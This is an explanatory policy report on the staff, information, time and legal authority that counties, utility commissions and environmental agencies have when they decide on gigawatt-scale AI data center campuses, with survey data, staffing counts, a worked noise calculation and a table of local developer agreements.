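# Capacity gaps in the local and state bodies that decide on frontier AI data centers

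## Who approves a hyperscale AI data center, and what capacity they need

A data center is a building or campus that houses computer servers and the equipment to power and cool them. Data centers have existed since the 1950s, but the ones that train and run large AI models are much larger. The International Energy Agency counts a facility as "hyperscale" once it draws 100 megawatts of electricity. That would supply about 80,000 American households, according to the South Dakota Legislative Research Council's *Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026), a memorandum for state legislators. The United States has about 600 such facilities, more than half of the world's total. Some of the newest planned campuses would use more than a gigawatt (1,000 megawatts) at peak, over ten times the hyperscale threshold, and cover over 1,000 acres, according to the Great Plains Institute (2026), an energy nonprofit.

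No national agency licenses data centers as such, though federal permits can apply to parts of a project. Federal pollution statutes apply everywhere, but state and local agencies issue many of the permits under them, as the Congressional Research Service's *Data Center Energy Infrastructure* explains. Most decisions therefore fall to counties, cities and townships, state utility commissions, and state or local environmental agencies. Legislatures created these bodies to deal with land use, monopoly prices and pollution, not AI.

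A local or state body needs five things to judge a gigawatt campus well. It needs staff with enough free hours to read the file, and expertise, such as an acoustic engineer who can find the weak assumption in a noise study. It needs information about the project, most of which the developer holds, and enough time between a complete application and the decision deadline. It also needs legal authority to demand documents, attach conditions and refuse the application. The capacity gap is the difference between what the body needs in these five areas and what it has.

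Money can fix only some of these shortfalls. A township can hire consultants, and Michigan law lets it charge the developer for them. But money can't give it a legal power that the state has withheld, and without that power it may also have no way to get the facts. Dave Eagle, a commissioner in Hood County, Texas, where developers have proposed eight data centers, told a town hall in February 2026, "We don't understand it and we need more information."

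### The approvals for a one-gigawatt campus

A developer who wants to put a gigawatt of servers on 1,000 acres of farmland needs approvals that overlap in time, and in most places no single official coordinates them.

| Approval | Who decides | What the body must find | What lies outside the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land use | County, city or township | The use suits the site under the local plan and code | Electric rates, air limits, what the servers compute |
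| Environmental review (some states) | Usually the agency giving the main approval | The study discloses serious effects and ways to reduce them | Setting permit limits |
| Air permit | State or local air agency | Emissions stay within limits | Noise, land use, electric rates |
| Water permits and supply | State agency, local water utility or district | Withdrawals, discharges and service meet the rules | Most effects unrelated to water |
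| Electric service | State utility commission | Rates and terms are just and reasonable | Where the data center goes |
| New power plants and lines | State utility commission | The public needs them | Whether the data center itself should exist |

### Land use

Developers often contact utilities and local officials before anyone files an application. They usually start by asking the local utility about power, according to the Citizens Research Council of Michigan's *Local Government Considerations in Hyperscale Data Center Development* (2026). Their site consultants commonly approach local officials anonymously and share details only after the officials sign a nondisclosure agreement. The process becomes public when the developer needs permission to use the land.

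Where a locality has zoning, its code divides the land into districts and lists the uses allowed in each. Zoning laws generally treat data centers as industrial or commercial, according to the law firm Foley & Lardner's *Navigating State Legislation for Building and Operating Data Centers*. If the code already allows that use on the parcel, the developer gets by-right approval. Staff check the drawings against written standards and sign off without a hearing or vote. Otherwise, the elected board must rezone the land, or the locality must grant a special use permit, which some states call a conditional use permit or a special exception. A special use permit lets officials attach conditions to the site. The National Association of Counties (NACo) gives typical requirements: setbacks of 200 to 500 feet from homes, noise of no more than 65 decibels at the property line, and a monitoring plan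 that triggers cuts in water use. The approval route therefore depends largely on code that a planning board may have written years ago with warehouses in mind. The Michigan council advises localities to reclassify hyperscale centers as special uses before an application arrives.

Even a board with full zoning power works within limits. Michigan's zoning statute bars a locality from excluding a land use entirely if someone has demonstrated a need for it there or in the surrounding area. No court has yet ruled on whether a hyperscale data center meets that test. The council also advises townships to leave the grid, air and water largely to the state and federal agencies that already regulate them, and to focus on noise, waste heat, light and construction traffic. This is sensible advice for a township with little staff time, but it works only if the state agencies examine the issues the township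 leaves to them.

Many localities obtain more from developers through contracts than through regulation. In a development agreement, the developer accepts binding obligations in exchange for cooperation or tax relief. Saline Township, Michigan, the site of a campus for Oracle and OpenAI, has a similar arrangement through a consent judgment, a settlement with the force of a court order. The judgment restricts expansion and noise and requires a cooling system that uses little water. It also commits the developer to pay $12 million to local funds and fire departments if the project receives a property tax exemption.

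Deadlines vary by state. Virginia allows a year for zoning actions, according to McGuireWoods' *2025 Data Center Policy Report* (2025). The 2026 version of the Code of Virginia's *Siting of data centers; site assessment* requires the locality to obtain, within that year, a sound assessment from any applicant that expects to need 100 megawatts or more. The applicant commissions the assessment. It gives the locality information it might not otherwise get, but someone on the public side still has to judge whether the acoustic model is reliable before the year ends.

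The same campus in rural Texas would avoid most of this process. Texas cities have zoning, but state law gives zoning power to only some counties, according to an opinion from the Texas Attorney General. The Texas Tribune (2026) found that nearly half of the data centers planned in the state would be on unincorporated land, outside any city, compared with 12 percent of existing ones. Robert Paterson, who teaches land-use planning at the University of Texas at Austin, told the paper that the state regards its counties as "rural toddlers." Hood County has a little more power than most because a 1999 law lets it protect the watershed of a local lake, and on that basis it reviews developers' concept plans. One developer has written to the county disputing its power to require even a concept plan. Two others have sued, one after the county revoked an approval over water and one after it delayed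 votes. Both cases were pending as of June 2026.

A recent West Virginia law bars counties and municipalities from limiting data centers "in any way," according to The Regulatory Review's *Jockeying for Control of AI Data Centers*. In Utah, by contrast, the Box Elder County commission had the authority to vote on a 40,000-acre campus and unanimously advanced it despite local protests. Rules also vary within states. UC Davis researchers who studied data center zoning and permitting in 12 states found that the rules differ widely between municipalities and change quickly. Developers with several candidate sites can choose among these rules, and the Tribune's figures on unincorporated land suggest that many do.

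### Environmental review

Some states, including California and New York, have general laws that require a study of a project's likely environmental effects before an agency may approve it. Texas has no such law, and the federal counterpart, the National Environmental Policy Act, applies only where a federal agency funds, permits or otherwise takes part in the project. These laws mainly require disclosure. In California, the agency must identify significant effects and adopt feasible ways to reduce them, but it may still approve a harmful project if it explains in writing why the benefits outweigh the harm. California gives agencies one year to complete a full report on a private project. Its law covers only decisions in which officials exercise judgment, so a by-right approval triggers no review.

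A review of this kind covers noise, traffic, water, air and energy together. In a state without one, each agency collects the facts relevant to its own permit, and nobody is required to combine them. The legal scholar Gocke, in *Public Utility's Potential*, describes an "energy/environmental law divide" around utility commissions. A gigawatt campus falls on both sides of that divide, since the commission examines the price of the power while the environmental agency examines the exhaust.

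### Air and water

The campus will need backup generators, and if the grid connection is slow, the developer may also install gas turbines to run the site in the meantime. The Clean Air Act classifies this equipment by its "potential to emit," the tonnage it could release in a year under its permit, even if it releases far less. A site above 100 tons a year needs a federal operating permit (Title V). New construction above 250 tons, or 100 tons for certain listed industries, needs a major-source permit, according to ICAC (2025), the trade association of companies that make pollution controls. In areas that fail air standards, the threshold depends on how polluted the air is.

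The developer of a major source must install the best available controls and show that the surrounding air will still meet national standards. The Clean Air Act gives the agency a year from a complete application to decide. Developers can avoid this process by accepting an enforceable cap that keeps the site's potential emissions below the major-source threshold, which makes it a "synthetic minor source," as Gibson Dunn's *EPA Launches Clean Air Act Resource for Data Centers* explains. The permit then comes faster and with less study, but its protection depends on whether the agency has the staff to check that operators stay under the cap.

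Data centers and their power suppliers often use minor-source permits, S&P Global reported in August 2026. The federal Environmental Protection Agency was then finalizing a rule to drop the national requirement that states give notice and hold hearings before issuing these permits. States could keep their own hearings, but in those that did not, neighbors would lose a chance to present facts to the permitting agency. A second EPA proposal would redefine when construction begins for permitting purposes. In *Data Centers and Air Quality*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig expects this change to affect the order in which developers build and obtain permits. If developers can build more before the permitting agency decides, the agency will find it harder to refuse a permit.

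Air agencies cannot refuse a permit because a project is noisy or raises electric bills, but a governor can sometimes use their permits to address such concerns. In September 2026 Governor Greg Abbott of Texas ordered the state's environmental agency to pause permits for data centers until an audit was complete, while grid managers gathered information on the projects' energy and water use (Texas Public Radio, *Gov. Abbott orders TCEQ to pause environmental permits for data centers*, 2026). By November 18 the agency was reviewing permits again (Rains, *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*, 2026). Hood County had wanted much the same information and was in court over its attempts to require it.

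Authority over water is more scattered. In Wisconsin, the Department of Natural Resources issues wetland and stormwater permits. The state utility commission approves the rates and construction of more than 575 water utilities but does not track how much water any one business uses. Some of the deciding bodies are very small. In Hood County, a local water utility board turned down the developer of an 862-acre campus, and the county then voted three to two to revoke its approval of the concept plan. The lawsuit followed about three weeks later.

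### Electricity

State utility commissions set electricity rates and approve utilities' spending. Haugen-Hoffart (2026), a North Dakota commissioner, wrote *What PSC regulates in data center boom* to correct residents' frequent assumption that the commission can stop a data center. Her commission regulates utilities and power systems, not data centers as standalone facilities. Nelson (2026), who chairs South Dakota's commission, gave a resident the same answer, but added that a data center building its own power plant or transmission line may need a commission permit. Wisconsin's utilities are obligated to serve the data centers in their territories, according to the Public Service Commission of Wisconsin's *The Public Service Commission and Data Centers*. Where utilities have this obligation, a commission can decide the terms on which a gigawatt-scale campus gets electricity, but it has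 no general power to deny it service.

Supplying a gigawatt usually requires new plants and lines that cost billions of dollars. *How State Utility Regulators Are Shaping AI Infrastructure Deployment* (Glosser, 2026) describes the tests that state utility commissions apply where one utility holds a monopoly. Before the utility builds a plant or line, it must show that the project serves "public convenience and necessity." When it later asks to recover the money, the commission decides whether the spending was prudent, meaning reasonable given what the utility knew at the time. The commission then divides the bill among customers by cost causation, the principle that a customer should pay for whatever the utility would not have built without that customer. Commissions have less say over new plants in states where companies compete to generate power. In all states, the Federal Energy Regulatory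 Commission governs wholesale power sales and much of interstate transmission.

Legislatures have begun to write special versions of these tests for large loads, the utilities' term for single customers big enough to need their own rules. Under Idaho's House Bill 911, a utility may serve a new load above 50 megawatts only under a contract that the commission has approved. The contract must pass a "no harm" test, cover the load's full share of new infrastructure costs, and include financial security in case the customer leaves early. South Dakota's law has a 10-megawatt threshold and requires the data center to pay all costs "fairly attributable" to it. Glosser counted 27 states with large-load bills pending in early 2026. A commission may also approve a large-load tariff, a published set of prices and terms for all such customers, which avoids negotiating each contract from scratch.

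Utility commissions work somewhat like courts. The utility files its case, other parties demand documents and offer testimony, and the commissioners (Wisconsin has three) decide based on the formal record, known as the docket. Some proceedings have statutory deadlines. Wisconsin's commission has 180 days from a complete application to rule on a large power plant, and its chair can add another 180. Other cases can take longer. In July 2026, South Dakota's commission was still working on two dockets, both with 2024 case numbers, about electric service for one proposed data center near Leola.

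The docket format gives commissions better access to information than most county boards have, though not full access. Utilities ask commissions to keep their data center contracts confidential, which limits outside scrutiny, according to the Harvard Electricity Law Initiative's *Extracting Profits from the Public* (2025). Commissions also have to judge which proposed projects are likely to be built. By May 2026, requests to connect large loads to the main Texas grid had reached 439 gigawatts, five times the grid's record peak, and energy experts doubted that developers would build all of the projects. The Kentucky Energy Planning and Inventory Commission's *Data Centers in Kentucky* (2026), a guide for officials, lists signs of a serious project: the developer has paid the utility for engineering studies, controls the site, has started local permitting, and has signed a service agreement.

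### Commissions as "hidden regulators" of AI

Some researchers think these powers amount to a form of AI policy. The best-known paper making this argument is *The Hidden Regulators*, which New York University's CSMaP published in November 2025 after interviewing commissioners and commission employees in 12 states. Scott Babwah Brennen, a co-author, told Pluribus News that commissions are now "important, if indirect, regulators of AI" (*Public utility commissions under microscope as proxy AI regulators*).

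The report identifies five powers that commissions hold. Rulemaking lets a commission write general requirements for large loads before any one developer applies. Rate setting determines how much of the cost of a new power plant the data center pays and how much falls on households. Permitting covers power plants and lines, and planning covers the long-range forecasts in which a utility shows how it will meet demand. Commissions also have an advisory role, which gives them influence over matters they do not decide. The NYU researchers argue that together these powers shape where, how and whether companies build data centers. They urge people who work on AI policy to take part in commission proceedings, which are often public but hard to find and follow.

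The argument is strong where it concerns the cost and pace of construction. A developer that must post security for a billion-dollar plant may shrink the campus or go to another state. Interviews are good evidence of the powers commissioners believe they hold, but weaker evidence of how often they use those powers against a large project. The duty to serve, where it exists, also limits how far they can go. The argument's focus on AI is harder to justify, because the standards of public convenience, prudence and cost causation all concern the power system, and none gives a commission grounds to ask what the servers will compute. South Dakota's largest operating data center mines cryptocurrency. If it grows to hyperscale size, as its owner expects, the state's commission will apply the same cost rule to it as to a campus that trains language models.

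## Surveys and staff counts

Counties and commissions can make little use of their legal powers without staff who have time to exercise them. Public records show some of how many people these bodies employ and how many posts they can't fill. Utility commissions report their staffing to legislators at budget time. The recent evidence on planners in counties, cities and townships comes from surveys, which mostly show whether a place has rules for data centers, not whether it has staff to apply them.

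### Local planners

Colorado's version is the Land Use and Planning Capacity Survey. The state wanted a local planner, or someone else who knew about land use, to fill it in, according to the Colorado Department of Local Affairs' *Notes from the Director* (2025). McFerson reported in *Notes from the CDO Director* that 191 municipalities and 53 counties responded. Colorado has about 270 municipalities and 64 counties, so most took part.

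*Municipal Land Use and Planning* (McHugh, 2026), a summary for the Colorado Municipal League, reports that 71 percent of responding municipalities do not regulate data centers. That figure includes towns with different reasons for having no rules. A mountain town may have none because nobody would build a data center there, while another town's code may treat a data center as an ordinary industrial building, in which case a developer could get by-right approval. The figure also leaves out counties, which control the unincorporated land where a 1,000-acre campus is most likely to fit.

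McHugh also reports that 44 percent of municipalities have at least some difficulty winning the public's support and trust for planning decisions, the most common difficulty among towns of every size. The answers on training are more relevant to planners' time. Municipalities most wanted help understanding new state laws on land use and housing, followed by help with affordable housing. Some Colorado localities also have until December 31, 2026 to add state-required sections on growth and water supply to their long-range plans, and any data center application would add to that work.

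The North Central Texas Council of Governments, an association of 238 local governments around Dallas and Fort Worth, asked more directly about readiness. In its *North Texas Data Center Growth Outpacing Local Infrastructure and Policy Readiness* (2026), 16 percent of respondents said their city or county has clear policies for evaluating data center proposals, and 72 percent disagreed. The survey began as a member's course project and ran from March 10 to 31, 2026. It drew 31 responses, which the council did not weight to represent the region. Some respondents seem to have skipped this question, since no whole number out of 31 comes to 72 percent. Eighteen out of 25 does, so the 16 percent is probably four local governments.

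The council sent the survey through its committees on public works, solid waste, water and sustainability. People who run pipes and treatment plants may see a data center differently from people who run zoning hearings, which may help explain why 96 percent of respondents named water supply as a system under strain. The sample of 31 places is too small to describe North Texas, but 18 of them had approved a data center in the past ten years or were considering one.

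Michigan has much better data. The University of Michigan's Center for Local, State, and Urban Policy (CLOSUP) surveys officials in the state's counties, townships, cities and villages. Its *Spring 2026 Michigan Public Policy Survey* (2026) received responses from 72 percent of jurisdictions between March 30 and June 9. The table combines its results on approaches from developers, ordinances (existing, in progress, planned or not planned) and moratoria, which are temporary halts on applications.

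| Share of Michigan jurisdictions (%) | Counties | Townships | Cities | Villages | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A developer has approached them about a site | 23 | 7 | 7 | 3 | 7 |
| Have a data center ordinance | 0 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Are developing one | 12 | 29 | 19 | 9 | 25 |
| Have none but plan one | 11 | 30 | 21 | 16 | 27 |
| Have none and no plans | 24 | 18 | 50 | 41 | 24 |
| Have a moratorium | 13 | 41 | 40 | 14 | 39 |
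| Are considering a moratorium | 74 | 35 | 14 | 19 | 33 |

Nearly eight times as many places had stopped taking applications as had written rules for judging them. Slightly different groups answered the two questions, since places with no suitable land skipped the one on ordinances and places that don't plan or zone skipped the one on moratoria, but that difference is far too small to explain the gap. Only 7 percent of all jurisdictions had heard from a developer, so most places with a moratorium probably had not and were using it to gain time before a proposal arrived.

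Jurisdictions with more than 30,000 people, which should be more likely to have professional planners, were no more likely to have an ordinance than those with fewer than 1,500. Only 3 percent of each group had one. However, 59 percent of the larger jurisdictions had a moratorium, compared with 19 percent of the smaller ones.

The questionnaire for CLOSUP's *Michigan Public Policy Survey* (2026) defines a large-scale data center as one of more than 10,000 square feet. Many supermarkets are bigger than that, so some of the approaches in the table may concern buildings far smaller than hyperscale. The questionnaire has no item on how many planners a jurisdiction employs, so the closest measure of need is what officials said would help them. According to CLOSUP, 57 percent said guidance on negotiating with developers would be very useful, and only 6 percent said it would be of little or no use.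 Better coordination between counties and local units would be very useful to 55 percent, and to 69 percent of counties. Officials have little reason not to call free help useful, so these answers are weak evidence of how large the shortfall is. They are better evidence of what kind of help is lacking, since slightly more officials gave the top rating to negotiation guidance than to coordination.

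### Logan County, Colorado

Best (2025) reported in *Massive Data Center Slated for Northeastern Colorado?* that Logan County, in northeastern Colorado, has a planning and building review staff of two. In 2025 a developer, Granite Renewables, proposed a data center there on about 4,000 acres, probably with its own solar farm and gas generation. The chair of the county's economic development corporation put the potential investment at $15 billion. The corporation's director did not learn of the project until September. In October the county commissioners declared a moratorium, which they first thought would last about 60 days.

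The two employees and the planning commission already had a full workload, revising the county's wind and solar rules and working on rules for battery storage, when the commissioners added data centers. The new site would be more than 130 times the size of any of the county's existing solar projects, which each cover 30 acres or less.

The site also raises questions well outside ordinary building review. Someone has to decide how the developer will replant former wheat land before the panels go up, so the soil doesn't blow away in dust storms. Volunteer fire departments may have to deal with battery fires. Nearly all the county's water comes from the South Platte River, which Colorado and Nebraska are already in a dispute over. Commissioner Jim Yahn, who wanted to know whether a data center could sit within a mile of the area's Minuteman missile silos, told an October meeting, "you have to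 understand, this is all new to us."

Logan County could not write all its rules from scratch, so commissioners consulted other counties and used material from the Colorado Energy Office. NextEra Energy, a large power company, offered sample regulations for batteries. The county also expected to raise its fees to pay for outside reviewers. It did produce rules, and by 2026 Law Week Colorado's *Data centers in Colorado* listed it among the counties taking the lead in regulating data centers. The county can adopt a water standard with a few months of meetings and a vote, but it has to find a hydrologist for each project to check the developer's water plan against that standard.

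### Utility commissions

State utility commissions are much larger than most planning offices, though the national totals are rough. In *8,126 Staff*, a column in the trade magazine *Public Utilities Fortnightly*, Mitnick counted 8,126 employees at 51 commissions, including the one in Washington, D.C. The count can be dated to about 2018 because he used the same unusual list of exclusions when he counted commissioners that spring for *197 Commissioners* (Mitnick 2018). In *We're Free for 8,283 State Commission Staff*, he reached a slightly different total, 8,283, by adding up the numbers on the website of the commissions' national association. California, Virginia, New York and Oklahoma have the same figures in both counts, which suggests that some of the entries were out of date.

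Commissions average 159 staff, but the counts range from 10 in Rhode Island to 940 in California. Some of that range comes from how states divide up the work. Rhode Island, Utah and Vermont have the three smallest commissions on Mitnick's list, and in all three a separate state agency employs many of the analysts who examine utilities' filings. New York's count includes the analysts at the Department of Public Service, which prepares the cases the commission votes on. Among the larger commissions, Virginia's 600 staff include people who regulate banks and insurers, and Oklahoma's 435 include people who regulate oil and gas wells.

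The Montana Public Service Commission (2024) gives newer figures for individual states. In March 2024, Idaho's commission had the equivalent of 55 full-time staff, North Dakota's had 43, Oregon's had 130, and South Dakota's had 31, up from 27 in Mitnick's count. South Dakota's staff now also have to apply the state's new rule that data centers pay their own costs, and Idaho's have to review every contract for a new load above 50 megawatts.

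The Maryland Public Service Commission had 175 regular posts in fiscal 2026. On the last day of 2025, 24 of them were vacant, about one in seven, and seven had been vacant for more than a year, according to the Maryland Department of Legislative Services' *Public Service Commission* (2026). Vacancies had fallen by 38 percent in a year despite a state hiring freeze, according to the commission's *Response to Department of Legislative Services Budget Analysis* (2026). Between 2019 and 2025, the number of filings the commission received each year rose from 4,488 to 10,773, and its hearings rose from 156 to 258.

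Pay is a large part of the Maryland commission's staffing problem. Candidates who turned the commission down reported offers $20,000 to $40,000 higher from federal agencies, utilities and private firms, and this pay gap made it hard to fill the post of chief engineer. A staff attorney can earn at most $136,003 without becoming a manager, and the commission estimates that the same lawyer would make at least $20,000 more at the D.C. Public Service Commission. The D.C. commission's *Schedule A* (2026) lists two attorney advisors at $192,464 and $205,217, though they may be more senior than the lawyers Maryland is trying to keep. Utilities and consulting firms also recruit staff whom the Maryland commission has trained.

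Vacancies then weaken the case for funding. Because so many posts were empty, the legislature's analysts recommended cutting the commission's 2027 budget by $704,828. The commission replied that the cut would make the posts harder to fill. The governor's budget adds three posts, bringing the total to 178, but all three are in human resources. The commission's main contact for hiring had been one person outside the agency, under a shared service, and processing had been slow and prone to error. The new posts may well speed up recruitment, but they add no staff to review load forecasts.

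Oklahoma's Public Utilities Division, which analyzes rate cases for the state's three commissioners, was short at least four employees in August 2025, according to OK Energy Today's *Regulator worried about growing number of rate cases before Corporation Commission* (2025). Its director had two more vacancies in other areas he oversaw. Commissioner Todd Hiett expected 11 cases to be open at once by early 2026, and a new state law had just cut the schedule for such cases from 240 days to 180. The division was short-staffed even though Oklahoma had one of the five largest commission staffs in Mitnick's count.

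Reports from other states are less detailed but similar. New York Focus' *New York’s Energy Transition Faces a Staffing Shortage* (2024) described a shortage at the Department of Public Service. The Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission (2026) told legislators in March that it had handled a record number of complex rate cases over several years. According to testimony published by Golden Dome VT (2026), Vermont's commission asked for about $5.3 million for fiscal 2027, 87 percent of it for salaries and benefits, and was spending reserves because projected revenue was $4.35 million. Agencies make these claims at budget hearings, where they have reason to overstate their strain. Vacancy counts and pay scales are harder to exaggerate, and Maryland's analysts reported theirs while arguing for a smaller budget.

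Commissions also depend on other parties to check utilities' claims, and those parties can be even smaller. In Wisconsin, the Citizens Utility Board, the nonprofit that represents customers in rate cases, has a smaller annual budget than big utilities in the state pay their top executives. It has six staff and about $1 million a year, according to E&E News' *Data center boom raises stakes for consumer advocates*.

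### Comparing staff with $200 billion in spending

State commissions together oversee about $200 billion a year in utility spending, and most are understaffed, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Affordability and Climate Agendas Run Through State Regulators*. Hua, Silverman and Thomas, two of them former state utility officials, use the same spending figure in an opinion article urging laid-off federal workers to apply for commission jobs. The spending averages $1 billion a year for each of the roughly 200 commissioners and, using Mitnick's figure of 8,126 staff, about $25 million per employee.

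A rough cost estimate supports the same conclusion. Excluding money passed on to customers as bill credits, Maryland's commission would spend $32.6 million in fiscal 2027, or about $183,000 per post. If every commission spent at that rate, they would cost around $1.5 billion a year in total, less than 1 percent of the spending under review. A commission that stopped a utility from building one large power plant for a data center that never arrived could save its state's customers more than its own annual budget.

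The ratio is still a poor guide to whether a commission can handle a data center case. The 8,126 staff include pipeline inspectors, complaint handlers and regulators of taxis and telephone companies, so far fewer could examine a power contract. The $200 billion overstates what commissions control. Maryland's commission, for example, regulates only the distribution part of an electric bill. A gigawatt campus has its largest effect on the costs of generation and long-distance transmission, which depend largely on markets and rates outside the commission's authority. The average also obscures differences between states. Five states had 36 percent of the staff, and Idaho had 55 people while California had several hundred.

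### Environmental agencies

Utility commissions are funded by customers' bills, state budgets or both, while state environmental agencies also receive federal money. The Federation of American Scientists points out that the federal infrastructure and climate laws of 2021 and 2022 sent large sums to state agencies, including air agencies, but nothing to utility commissions. Federal grants also pay for some of the routine work of state air programs. A federal budget cut can therefore reduce a state's permit-writing staff at the same time as the Environmental Protection Agency leaves more of the work to the state. Commission payrolls are largely protected from such cuts.

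The Clean Air Act requires states to charge major polluters enough in fees to cover the cost of the federal operating permit program. A data center that accepts an emissions cap to stay below the program's threshold avoids those fees, though a state may charge smaller polluters its own fees. As more data centers accept caps, states must pay for more of the work of checking compliance with other money.

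### What headcounts cannot show

The total of 24 vacancies doesn't distinguish between posts, though one missing chief engineer can matter more in a data center case than several missing complaint handlers. Many of Maryland's commission staff need advanced degrees in fields such as engineering, economics or law, and many testify under oath, where they have to criticize the work of nationally known experts hired by other parties. RMI's *The People Element*, a brief based on interviews with experts, describes staff numbers as only part of the difficulty, along with skills, leadership and how well divisions work together. Commissions can also gain expertise without adding staff by hiring outside experts. Maryland's 2027 budget has $1.9 million for them, more than double what the commission spent in 2025. NARUC, the commissions' national association, has also seen commissions rely on outside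 experts where staff numbers have not grown.

Workload figures have a similar weakness. Maryland's 10,773 filings in 2025 included five new rate cases, and a filing can be a one-page letter or a thousand pages of testimony. It would be more useful to know how many hours an engineer or economist can spend on one case before the deadline. The information for Oklahoma comes closest, with 11 cases, 180 days and a known staff shortage in the division that does the work, but it doesn't include the number of analysts on each case.

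The hardest of these questions is whether more staff would lead to different decisions. Logan County wrote data center rules with a two-person office, while most of Michigan's largest localities had no such rules. Extra analysts might catch an inflated load forecast that an overworked one would miss, but commissioners would still have to act on the findings, and the legislature's deadline would stay the same.

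A fair test of whether staff numbers matter would compare similar cases before and after a commission grew. Wisconsin could provide one, since its commission recently won approval for 23 new staff, mainly to evaluate power plants and transmission lines. If the added staff make a difference, it should show in the commission's orders, for instance in how much of a utility's proposed spending it rejects or how much financial security it requires from a data center before the utility builds.

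## County planning files: what applicants submit and how decisions were made

Planning files show how planners handle applications better than staffing numbers do. A data center developer submits drawings and studies to the county, and has paid for nearly all of them. The planner compares them with the county's code and long-range plan, writes a staff report and recommends a decision to the board. The quality of that advice depends heavily on which of the developer's figures anyone working for the public can check.

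### What the application contains

A county usually asks for the site's location and layout, projected electrical load, cooling capacity and construction schedule. If the project needs a rezoning or a special use permit, the developer normally adds a written case that the project suits the area, along with studies of noise, water, traffic and economic effects. The developer picks the consultants for these studies and gives them the design assumptions, so even careful work can produce a bad forecast if those assumptions are wrong.

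A planner can check anything that appears on a map or in the code, such as the distance from a generator yard to the nearest house. Performance figures for the equipment are harder to check, and sometimes the developer doesn't have them either. In 2025, the city of Fort Meade, Florida, gave the developer Stonebridge a zoning change and a tax break for a campus that would need 1.2 gigawatts. When the city's planning commission backed a 20-year agreement with the company in April 2026, the public still did not know who would lease or buy the buildings, according to WUSF's *Fort Meade is one step closer* (2026). The tenant will choose the servers, which largely determine the cooling equipment, its noise and its water use. Until there is a tenant, the application can contain only estimates of these.

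The city commission approved the agreement unanimously. Florida's commerce secretary, J. Alex Kelly, wrote to the mayor that the 4.4-million-square-foot project was far from ready, Tampa Bay 28 reported. State officials also thought the developer had badly underestimated how much drinking water the campus would need.

### The noise study

The local data center measures in *Before Breaking Ground*, a 2026 guide for local governments from the Federation of American Scientists, repeatedly address noise, water and household electric bills. The core of the noise study in the planning file is short enough to work through by hand.

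The decibel scale is logarithmic. Each extra 10 decibels means ten times as much sound energy, which people hear as roughly twice as loud. For identical machines running together, the level at a distance is

L = L₁ + 10 log₁₀(N) − 20 log₁₀(d/d₀)

where L₁ is the level of one machine at a reference distance d₀, N is the number of machines, and d is the distance to the listener. One hundred machines add 20 decibels to the level of one, and standing ten times as far away takes 20 off. Switching off half the machines removes only 3.

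Suppose a developer plans 100 cooling units and reports that each produces 70 decibels at 30 feet. If they all stood in one spot, together they would produce 90 decibels at 30 feet and 70 at a property line 300 feet away. The level at the property line would exceed the 65-decibel limit that the National Association of Counties describes as typical.

| Change to the example | Level at the property line (decibels) |
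|---|---|
| No change | 70 |
| Half the units off | 67 |
| Property line at 600 feet instead of 300 | 64 |
| Each unit 10 decibels quieter | 60 |
| Each unit 5 decibels louder | 75 |

To meet the limit by switching units off, the operator would have to stop more than two-thirds of them. Running a hundred units instead of one adds 20 decibels, and the distance to the property line reduces the level by 20, so the level there equals that of one unit at 30 feet. A planner can confirm the number of units and the distance from the drawings. Whether the project passes then depends on the sound level of one unit, which the applicant supplies.

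A planner can ask for the manufacturer's test report behind the noise figure, unless the developer has not yet chosen an equipment model. A good report gives the model, the measurement distance and the fan speed. By a common engineering rule, slowing a fan by a fifth cuts its noise by about 5 decibels, more than switching off half the units would. An engineer who models the fans at 80 percent speed may therefore find that a site meets the limit, even though it would exceed it on a hot night with the fans at full speed.

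The formula also ignores how the units are arranged. They sit in rows across a roof, so sound near the building fades more slowly than the formula predicts. It leaves out walls, which block some of the sound, and soft ground, which absorbs some. The decibel scale in most noise codes gives little weight to low-pitched hum, which can bother neighbors at levels the code permits. A specialist can correct for these effects, but the corrections may change the result by several decibels, and a planner without training can't readily check them.

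In July 2025 the planning and zoning board of Monroe County, Georgia, voted unanimously against rezoning 900 mostly wooded acres near homes and horse farms for a data center. The fear that nobody could predict the noise precisely led to the motion, according to GPB (2025), Georgia's public broadcaster. Some of the expertise at the hearing came from residents in the audience. One knew the data center business, and another, Jeff Ruggieri, ran the neighboring county's planning commission. Most rural counties can't count on having residents with that kind of experience. The county commission also voted no a week later, despite the promise of millions of dollars a year, according to Blankenship (2025).

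A county can rely less on forecasts by setting a noise limit and measuring the noise after the site opens. This moves the risk to the operator if someone does the measuring. But by then the county is enforcing its limit against a finished building that may have cost billions of dollars.

### Water and jobs

Forecasts of a data center's water use depend mainly on its cooling design. Nearly all the electricity a data center uses ends up as heat, and evaporating a liter of water carries off about two-thirds of a kilowatt-hour. A 100-megawatt site that shed all its heat by evaporation would use roughly 900,000 gallons of water a day. A site of the same size with sealed liquid loops and outdoor fans might use almost no water for cooling, though it would probably need more electricity. A planner needs to know both the site's megawatts and its cooling design to make this quick estimate.

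Job forecasts mix figures of different quality. The developer of a project in St. Louis projected 1,050 construction jobs, about 200 permanent jobs and 176 further jobs in the surrounding community. The construction jobs end when the buildings are finished. The permanent jobs can be compared with staffing at existing data centers. The 176 further jobs are a forecast of knock-on effects, and probably no one could count them afterward.

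The number of permanent jobs matters most where a locality gives up tax revenue to get them. El Paso, Texas, made its incentives conditional on an $800 million investment and 50 jobs. The federation estimates that the city and county incentives for the first phase are worth about $110 million, or $2.2 million per job. The city may still gain more in taxes than it gives up, but the jobs alone would not justify that price.

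### What ten localities got in writing

A locality that can't check a forecast can ask the developer to commit to the forecast result in an agreement. The federation collected ten agreements between localities and data center developers, nine of them through public records requests. Its table compares their terms on noise, water and jobs, and includes some terms from related permits.

| Locality | Noise | Water | Jobs |
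|---|---|---|---|
| Lancaster, Pennsylvania | No decibel limit; one complaint every two years | 20,000 gallons a day | Hiring plan to follow |
| Frederick County, Maryland | 55 decibels at the boundary | Drinking water allocation falls from 1.5 million to 300,000 gallons a day once a reclaimed-water system opens | None |
| Festus, Missouri | 60 decibels at residential property lines, as in the city code | Left to later agreements | None |
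| St. Louis, Missouri | No decibel limit; yearly outside report | Closed-loop cooling, no volume limit | Damages if hiring falls short |
| DeKalb, Illinois | No decibel limit | None | None |
| Pima County, Arizona | None | Air cooling; domestic use only | Projections only |
| Cedar Rapids, Iowa | None | None | At least 15 per phase |
| Marysville, Ohio | None | None | About 50, as an estimate |
| El Paso, Texas | None | In a separate agreement | 50, with smaller tax grants for a shortfall |
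| Warrenton, Missouri | None | None | 70, with extra payments for a shortfall |

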